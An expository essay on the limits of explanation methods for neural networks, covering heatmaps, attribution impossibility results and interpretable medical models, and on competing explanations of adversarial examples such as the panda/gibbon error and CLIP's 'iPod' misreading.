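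The study also included TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with a set of example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only detect concepts that the user thinks to test for.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had heard about possible shortcuts and some had not. Without any explanation, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4. Among people who had not heard about shortcuts, it fell to 3 when they were given SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV or a list of influential training pictures. These explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only people who had heard about possible shortcuts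 and also had TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It notes that researchers have no agreed method for comparing explanations, which helps account for the disagreement. Its approach again compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. A positive result shows that the explanation carries some information about the fault, but not that a person with one network and one heatmap could find it.

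### What the scores cannot guarantee

Better heatmaps might solve some of these problems, but not all of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for a whole family of methods that includes Shapley values and integrated gradients. These methods are complete, meaning that the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline μ:

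$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

They are also linear, so if the model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone.

A model with a single input illustrates a problem with completeness. Suppose a bank's model gives a 20 per cent chance of approval at a baseline income and a 70 per cent chance at an applicant's income. Any complete method must give income a score of 0.5, the difference between the two. The score is the same whether the chance is still rising at the applicant's income, has levelled off or has begun to fall, so it doesn't show whether earning a little more would help.

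Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version. Pick any score for an input and any behaviour of the model near the example. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, it contains a model with both that score and that behaviour. A person who has only the score therefore can't do better than guessing, in the sense that no rule for interpreting it works for all the models that might lie behind it:

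$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real effects that the rule detects, and specificity is the share of non-effects that it dismisses. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit.

A worst-case theorem may be a poor guide to the networks that training produces, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small pictures. They then used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME often did better on tables, but on pictures every method did about as well as guessing.

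The result for pictures probably makes heatmaps look less useful than they are in everyday practice. The experiments tested single pixels, but people read a heatmap for whole regions, and a region may matter even if none of its pixels matters much. Still, the result applies directly to anyone who treats an individual score as a prediction of what would happen if that input changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model that question directly by changing the input and running the model again. They give a formula for the chance of detecting a dependence after n runs:

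$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the input may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs detect a real dependence on one pixel 92 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. A similar guarantee for a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is still feasible, but nobody could search a whole photograph this way.

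*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose two inputs carry the same information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. One model uses only centimetres, and another, equally accurate, uses only inches. A faithful ranking puts centimetres first for one model and inches first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

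This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to use a model to learn which factors affect a disease, but less for explaining one network's error. Someone investigating why GoogLeNet misclassified the panda has to explain that network as it is, and can accept that another equally accurate network would need a different explanation.

### Where heatmaps have worked

Post hoc methods have also led to real discoveries. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he was relying on the questioner's subtle facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see that person's face. Researchers now use his name for models that solve a task using an unintended cue.

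In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used heatmaps to show that an image classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly used LIME, which they introduced in 2016, to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

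A tag and a patch of snow are visible, occupy a definite part of the picture and mean something to people. They are also easy to check, because an investigator who suspects a cue from a heatmap can test it by editing the picture. For example, the investigator can erase the tag from a picture of a horse, or paste it into a picture of something else, and see whether the network's label changes. The need for this test fits the 2022 study, in which heatmaps could mark a visible cue but could not establish that the network used it.

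An investigator has much less to work with in the panda case. She could run integrated gradients with the original photograph as the baseline, and the pixels' scores would add up exactly to the rise in the gibbon score. But because the attack changed the whole picture slightly, she could divide the credit correctly among the pixels and still be unable to put a reason for the error into words.

### Models that people can read from the start

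In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that people should not try to explain opaque models used for such decisions. She argues that explaining them is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm, and that developers could instead build models people can understand directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports this by distinguishing low-stakes from high-stakes decisions. The field developed around tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions a single error may be too many, and the paper questions whether an opaque model is ever necessary for them. It also criticizes most developers for not even trying to build a readable one.

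This argument draws heavily on a case from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, a network ranked the one who died as higher risk 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

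One of the less accurate models learned rules that anyone could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

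The project assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its members knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received special care, a network might have learned to send them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but people could see the weight responsible and change it.

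Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a type of model that adds up separate functions of single facts and of a few pairs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here y is whether the patient died, and g converts the probability of death into a risk score. Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can look at. The curve for age subtracts 0.25 from the score of patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those 85 and older. If g is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual for these models, this difference multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The model has 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of variables.

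This model ranked patients correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched them. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw that term. In the other terms, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, possibly for the same reason. The curve for heart rate looked strange until they discovered that every normal heart rate had been recorded as zero.

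Deleting a term may not remove a pattern completely, because other facts on the list, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, may carry some of the same information as the asthma term. But a doctor can inspect those terms too, which she could not do with the neural network.

### The trouble with pixels

The pneumonia data suited a readable model because people had already interpreted much of the raw evidence. For example, one of the 46 facts is whether the chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and someone had to look at the X-ray to record it. A model that starts from the X-ray itself receives only brightness values, as does a model given the panda picture. An additive model for GoogLeNet's input would need 150,528 curves, each showing how the brightness of one point affects the chance of a panda. No such curve would mean anything, since the animal could be anywhere in the picture.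 Adding pairs of inputs would not help a reader either, because the picture allows about 11.3 billion pairs, compared with 1,035 for the pneumonia data. Free text poses a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

Concept-bottleneck models are one attempt to avoid this problem. A neural network first converts the picture into a list of properties that people have chosen and named, such as long arms or black eye patches. A simple final step then computes the label from that list alone. If the model labels a panda as a gibbon, an investigator can see that it wrongly listed long arms, correct that entry, and check whether the label changes.

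She still wouldn't know why the model reported long arms, because an ordinary network produced that entry from the pixels. An attacker could alter the list by changing the pixels, just as he could alter a label. The designers also have to name every useful property in advance. If the list is too short, training may encode extra information in the entries, so that 0.62 for "long arms" conveys something different from 0.61 and the names no longer describe what the entries do.

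*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) claims less. It describes an image classifier called HiT whose decisions people can read patch by patch. It tests the resulting maps with the 2018 method, replacing the trained weights layer by layer. The new maps looked little like the originals, so HiT's maps depend on what it has learned and avoid the failure of guided backpropagation. However, a map of patches shows only where the evidence was, not how the model interpreted it. If HiT mistook a panda for a gibbon, the map might mark the face without showing what about the face looked like a gibbon's.

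Readability therefore seems easiest to achieve where the inputs already have meanings, as in medical records, credit files and court records. Rudin lists computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace opaque ones, but both designs described here leave some steps between an image's pixels and its label unexplained.

### Relying on tests instead

The other conclusion is that people may rely on an opaque model if thorough tests show that it works. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this view reliabilism and presents it and readable design as the main alternatives to post hoc explanation in medicine. He considers opacity a problem only to the extent that it stops people from knowing whether a model will work on new patients, or stops doctors from combining the model's output well with their own judgement.

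Defenders of this view point out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent its return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, insisting on the readable one harms some patients.

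They also have an answer to the asthma case. The model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is what its data described. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without that care. Data on each patient's treatment would have helped any model separate the two. A readable model can even encourage the mistake, because a doctor who sees a curve for asthma may think it shows the effect of asthma itself.

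The philosopher Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether the black-box problem exists as people usually describe it. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that prompted the demand for explanations. The table of scores for f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) supports part of this complaint, since all its rows count as explanations of the same output. But the vagueness disappears once someone asks a specific question, such as whether the label would change if the tag were removed.

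The best reply to reliabilism is that tests miss cases nobody thought to include. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* makes this point about the pneumonia project, where the network's high accuracy on the test data did not make it safe. The test patients had come through the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care. A model that predicts low risk for patients with asthma is usually right on such data, so the dangerous pattern would have improved its test result.

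More data of the same kind would not have helped. If a model makes no mistakes in 4,352 randomly chosen cases, the size of the 2015 test set, its true error rate is probably below 3/4,352, or about 0.07 per cent. But that calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, which is no longer true once doctors start sending patients home on the model's advice.

Reliabilists can answer that the right test is a clinical trial in which the model's advice affects treatment, as it would in practice. Such a trial could reveal the problem, but possibly only after patients with asthma were harmed, and only if enough of them took part or someone thought to count them separately. In the actual project, the people training the models noticed one strange rule before any trial because they could read it. The doctors they asked explained the pattern behind it.

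Adversarial examples show the same limit in image recognition. GoogLeNet's result in the 2014 competition was evidence of how well it would label similar photographs, but did not indicate that it would make the panda error. RobustBench now tests for adversarial changes, but no benchmark could do so until researchers discovered that such changes were possible.

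## What caused the panda error: unseen patterns or interference

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for what the change to the panda photograph did inside GoogLeNet. The change may have added faint patterns that occur in photographs of gibbons but that people don't notice. Or it may have slightly activated many features that are unrelated to gibbons but whose directions inside the network overlap with the one for "gibbon".

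An investigator would have to explain the error differently in each case. If the patterns are real, the picture contained some evidence for "gibbon", though people have no name for it. If the cause was interference, the picture contained no such evidence, and only the arrangement of features inside the network explains the label.

### Patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the training labels, whether or not people can see it. Training rewards only accuracy, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

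They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0$$

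The features that matter here are useful on unaltered images but not under attack. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its usefulness under attack equals its original usefulness minus the furthest the attacker can move it. Suppose a broad patch of colour has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Its usefulness under attack is 0.7. If a fine texture has a usefulness of 0.6 and the attacker can move it by 0.9, its usefulness falls to −0.3, which means it favours the wrong class.

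### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether attacks really change such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class and altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave it that label.
3. They recorded the target class as the picture's new label. A person would still see a cat, for example, but the label might now say "deer".
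4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose each target class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, labeling every cat "deer", every deer "dog" and so on. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
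|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is more surprising, despite its lower score, because in that version everything a person can see in the training pictures suggests the wrong answer. A network that learned the visible shape of a cat from them would call it a deer and fail on ordinary cats. The new network got 43.7 per cent right, whereas guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would get 10 per cent, so the alterations towards "cat" must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats.

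A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns instead. Ilyas and colleagues took a network that had already undergone adversarial training. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the training picture. The altered picture kept mainly the features that the robust network relied on. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified normal test pictures well and resisted attacks on them. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training pictures contain, not only on how networks learn.

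This account also explains why attacks made for one network work on others. Networks that learn from similar photographs should find similar patterns. Of five network designs trained on the relabelled pictures, those that learned the most were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If they are right, a heatmap that marked only the panda's face would leave out part of the evidence the network used.

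The conclusion may be too strong, because people might be able to describe patterns they haven't noticed yet. But Goh's search for examples suggests that describing them won't be easy. He took the data for a linear classifier that told frogs from trucks and split it into patterns from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were more fragile but less useful, and no single pattern was both fragile and clearly useful. He had to build one by combining patterns, either adding up many fragile ones that each weakly predicted the label or mixing a robust, useful one with a fragile, useless one. Goh considers the mixture a sign that the definition is flawed, since only the robust part makes it useful. A sum of many weak patterns may predict "gibbon" without resembling anything people would call part of a gibbon.

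### Whether the new network learned something else

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the experiment, with the researchers' replies. Some comments offered other explanations for the new network's success.

The alterations may have slightly strengthened visible features. If the labels are random, a visible feature such as the outline of a cat has no connection with them at first, so even a slight push towards "cat" creates one that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled pictures, it got 23.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right. Some of the success with random labels therefore came from visible features, and a more flexible classifier might have found more of them. The same method gave 6.81 per cent on the fixed-rule pictures,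 below chance. Visible features misled the classifier there, as the design intended, so they can't easily explain the 43.7 per cent.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the pictures don't need altering. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 per cent of test pictures right, and used it to label the training pictures. He then kept only the 18,768 pictures it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these mistakes still got 49.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures right. In another version, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothes read 91 per cent of real digits correctly.

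Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them. A copy can learn how the original classifies from its errors, just as it could from its correct answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues largely accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but deny that it counts against their view. If a network labels a horse on a green background "frog", a copy may learn that green goes with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs because the two do tend to appear together. A copy that learned only useless quirks would do badly on ordinary pictures.

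### Attacks that teach nothing

The strongest objection to a purely pattern-based account came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built attacks that fool one network by exploiting something peculiar to it. Besides the target network f, he trained ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same task. His method changed the picture x to lower the sum

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

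where L is the loss, t is the wrong label and y the correct one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. A pattern that all the networks have learned from the photographs would lower the first term but raise the second, so the method avoids it.

He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, with a standard attack and with his own.

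| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered pictures: agrees with the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: agrees with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With his attack, the new network learned to call every cat a deer, as a person would have from the same training set. It learned nothing about the real classes from the alterations, although they had fooled the target network almost every time. This also limits Wallace's explanation, because the labels in both columns agree with the target network's own answers, yet a new network learned something useful only with the standard attack.

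The first column shows that the size of the original effect depends on the set-up. With Nakkiran's settings, the network trained on standard attacks matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, so it relied more on what people can see than on the hidden patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own fixed-rule networks.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the pictures contain no fragile patterns. Every picture is all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a large network had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify almost any test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

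The researchers reply that they never claimed useful patterns were the only cause. They said so in a footnote to their paper, and Engstrom and colleagues repeat that attacks can also exploit plain defects. They maintain that removing the defects would not make networks robust, because the useful patterns would remain. They also point out that the attacks from which networks learned nothing were the ones that did not work on other networks, as their account predicts.

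Nakkiran concludes that the kind of adversarial example depends on the method used to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the ordinary gradient and did nothing to avoid shared patterns, so the altered panda picture probably contained some. These may not have been patterns of gibbons, since the published formula only moves the picture away from "panda". A version of the relabelling experiment could test whether they were. Researchers would alter many panda photographs by the same method, keep those that GoogLeNet labels "gibbon", and train a new network with them as its only examples of "gibbon". If the new network then recognised real gibbons, the altered pandas must have contained evidence of gibbons.

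### Artefacts

Even if the patterns predict the label, some may be artefacts of the way an instrument processes what it records, rather than properties of the animals. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the patterns are more than noise in one training set. People may miss them because human eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they can't grasp fine patterns that extend over a whole picture.

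The bright discs that lens flare adds to a photograph taken towards the sun are artefacts. A viewer may mistake them for objects in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun was. A network might produce a similar artefact when it processes fur, which could help it identify gibbons in ordinary photographs but mislead it on altered ones. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish such an artefact from a real property of gibbons, because a second network of a similar kind would probably produce the same artefact.

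### Many small overlaps

Elhage and colleagues, who described superposition, suggested that interference between overlapping features could make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) develop this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and think such interference may be the main cause of these examples.

If feature i overlaps the target feature by cᵢ and the attacker pushes it by δᵢ, the false signal in the target feature is

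$$\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose 100 features each overlap the gibbon feature by 0.05. Pushing one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the gibbon reading. Pushing all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, half the reading that a real gibbon feature at strength 1 would produce. If the pushes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.05.

A bias that subtracts 0.3 would protect the network on ordinary pictures. For instance, five of the features at full strength would contribute 0.25, and the bias would remove it. The attack would contribute 0.5, leaving a false reading of 0.2 after the bias. Later layers receive this false reading as input, and the attacker can exploit their overlaps too, so errors can build up through the network.

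The interference account explains why the pattern added to the panda looks like noise, since it would be a mixture of many unrelated features. But it adds up small changes in the same way as the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Small changes also add up in the classifier of 3s and 7s, which has only one weighted sum and no hidden features that could overlap. So the fact that small changes add up isn't enough to show that overlap caused the panda error.

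### An attack predicted from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on a task where they knew every feature (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026). Each input lists the amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the list into fewer numbers than there are classes, so the directions for the classes overlap. The researchers could recompute the correct label after every attack, so they knew that a changed answer was a mistake.

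They proved which change of a given length most favours class k over class j:

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The columns of Wₑ are the directions in which the network stores the evidence, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which it reads the two scores. For example, suppose five classes are arranged like the pentagon from the toy models, with directions 72° apart for both storing and reading, and an attacker makes a change of length 0.2 that favours class 2 over class 1.

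| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.52 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.38 |

Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but class 2 now has the highest score. The attack changes classes 3 and 5 the most, although they have nothing to do with either label. Someone who saw only the evidence would find the attack arbitrary. If the five directions were at right angles, the best attack would change only classes 1 and 2, and the network would switch its answer only when class 2 had more evidence.

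Stevinson and colleagues also ran a standard attack that didn't use the formula, and it found nearly the same changes as the formula gives. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks designed for one network also worked on another when features overlapped in similar ways in both, and the success rate rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the arrangements of features became more similar. The researchers then inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and other collections of small photographs, and report that successful attacks had the predicted structure there as well.

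They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and say their account complements the others. Their argument that overlap is common in real classifiers also applies less directly to GoogLeNet. One of their examples, ResNet-18, computes its scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be at right angles. GoogLeNet computes its 1,000 scores from 1,024 numbers, so its class directions could be. Its classes may still overlap, and its earlier layers may hold far more features than neurons, but nobody can infer either from the number of classes.

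A formula that predicts attacks also doesn't establish what causes them in a trained image network. In a linear model, the weights determine the best attack, regardless of why they have those values, and any good search will find it. Shi and colleagues' survey includes adversarial vulnerability among the things that superposition might explain. They reserve the strongest claims about a feature for studies that intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour. To meet that standard, someone would have to reduce the overlap in a real network and show that attacks become harder.

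### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis made that intervention in toy networks, which stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and varied how often features appeared in the data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped at one point, where features had formed pairs with opposite directions. This fits the account, because a feature then produces a negative false signal in its partner, which the ReLU step sets to zero.

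They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they could test only whether changing a network's robustness affects its superposition. They took versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks of different sizes and measured how well sparse autoencoders reproduced the networks' activations. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

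The pattern-based account does offer an explanation, however. If adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile patterns, the network has fewer features left, and an autoencoder will reproduce them more easily. Superposition would then fall as a side effect, whether or not it had caused the vulnerability.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in ResNet-18 on ordinary and altered pictures. If attacks work by pushing many features at once, the number should rise.

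| Part of the network | Ordinary pictures | One-step attack | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Last stage | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The repeated attack almost tripled the number of features the autoencoder needed in the last stage, as the interference account predicts. But the autoencoder might also need more features simply because altered pictures are unlike those it learned from. The one-step attack, which produced the panda error, raised the number there by only 2 per cent. One would expect a clearer rise if false signals had built up through GoogLeNet and raised the gibbon score. However, these figures are averages from ResNet-18, a different network, so they are weak evidence about a single picture in GoogLeNet.

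### An attempt to join the accounts

The two explanations may describe the same event. The network could have learned fragile patterns from the photographs and stored them in superposition. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by saying that attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. For their explanation to hold, a feature that overlaps with "gibbon" would often have to occur together with gibbons. This is possible, since Stevinson and colleagues find that correlations in the data affect which features overlap. Faint traces of such features could then both raise the gibbon score and help another network learn something true about gibbons.

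In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, the independent researcher Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this on a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for fragile patterns. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the network with ordinary training dropped none.

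The design made this outcome very likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and each attack was 10 per cent of the typical size of the whole input, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. An attack therefore had a size of roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. Keeping the weak features would have been of little use to any network that had to withstand such attacks. Unlike the patterns in the photographs, the weak features also didn't predict a label, because the toy network only had to reproduce its input.

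If the sequence also holds in real networks, it weakens part of the case for interference, because the pattern-based account would then predict less superposition in robust networks.

### What people notice

If the altered pixels contain real information about the wrong label, people might be slightly sensitive to it too. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations were designed to fool many networks at once, and they also shifted people's answers towards the wrong class. The same alterations had less effect when turned upside down, so the extra noise alone doesn't explain the result.

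Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people as much time as they wanted and asked them which label a machine had chosen for an adversarial picture. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, people picked the machine's label well above chance for most of the pictures.

Both results suggest that some attacks contain patterns that mean something to people, which favours the unseen-patterns account for those attacks, but neither result extends easily to the panda. The changes that influenced people at a glance had to work on many networks and were larger than the panda's single step in brightness. In the guessing study, people picked the machine's label from a short list, so they may have gone by a colour or an outline without seeing the object. Some of the pictures in that study were also abstract patterns that were not made from a photograph.

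### An experiment that would separate the accounts

To compare the two causes, researchers would have to vary each one independently in a large network that classifies natural photographs. Training on data from Ilyas and colleagues' companion experiment could remove most of the fragile patterns. Reducing overlap is harder. Stevinson and colleagues varied it in small image classifiers by narrowing the layers, but a narrower layer also limits what the network can represent. Researchers might instead use much wider layers or penalize overlap during training, and then compare networks with similar accuracy on unaltered pictures. They could train four networks of the same basic design, with neither change, either one, or both.

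| Training pictures | Overlap between features | Prediction if fragile patterns are the cause | Prediction if interference is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Ordinary | Reduced | Vulnerable | Robust |
| Fragile patterns removed | Ordinary | Robust | Vulnerable |
| Fragile patterns removed | Reduced | Robust | Robust |

The results in the two middle rows would show which account is right, and intermediate results there would show how much each cause contributes. In the second row, however, the penalty on overlap might also make the network drop the fragile patterns, so the researchers would have to repeat the relabelling experiment to confirm that the network still uses them. In the third row, removing patterns leaves fewer features and so also reduces overlap, as in Elimadi's toy network. The researchers would therefore have to narrow the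 layers until the overlap returned to its normal level.

Both checks require measuring how much a network's features overlap, but nobody knows those features in advance. Sparse autoencoders can only estimate the overlap, and they can miss or merge features. A researcher could still run the check in the second row without a complete list of features. They would reduce the overlap among the features an autoencoder finds, and make equally large changes to random directions in a control network. If attacks became harder only in the first network, and it still used the fragile patterns, interference would have to be part of the cause.

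## Errors traced inside the network, and what the model says about them

Nobody has yet shown which explanation of the panda error is right, but researchers have traced some other errors further into the network and tested some of their explanations by intervention. They have come closest to confirming an explanation in language models, whose features are often easier to name than those in a picture of a panda.

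### An apple classified as an iPod

In 2021 OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, an image model. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Unlike the change to the panda, the note is easy to see, and its connection to the wrong answer is obvious.

CLIP learned from pictures on the internet and the text that came with them. One part of it processes pictures and another processes text, and training brought the two parts' results for matching pairs closer together. A user can therefore supply any list of labels in words, and CLIP picks the one that fits the picture best. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score of a label as

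$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^\top W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here x_img lists the activations of the neurons near the end of the picture part, x_text is the text part's output for the label, and W is a table of weights. For a given label, W·x_text gives one weight per neuron, so the score is a weighted sum of neuron activations, adjusted for size.

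Many of these neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". The score depends on how active such a neuron is, not on whether an object or a word activated it. If "iPod" works the same way, a written label can raise the score as much as the device itself.

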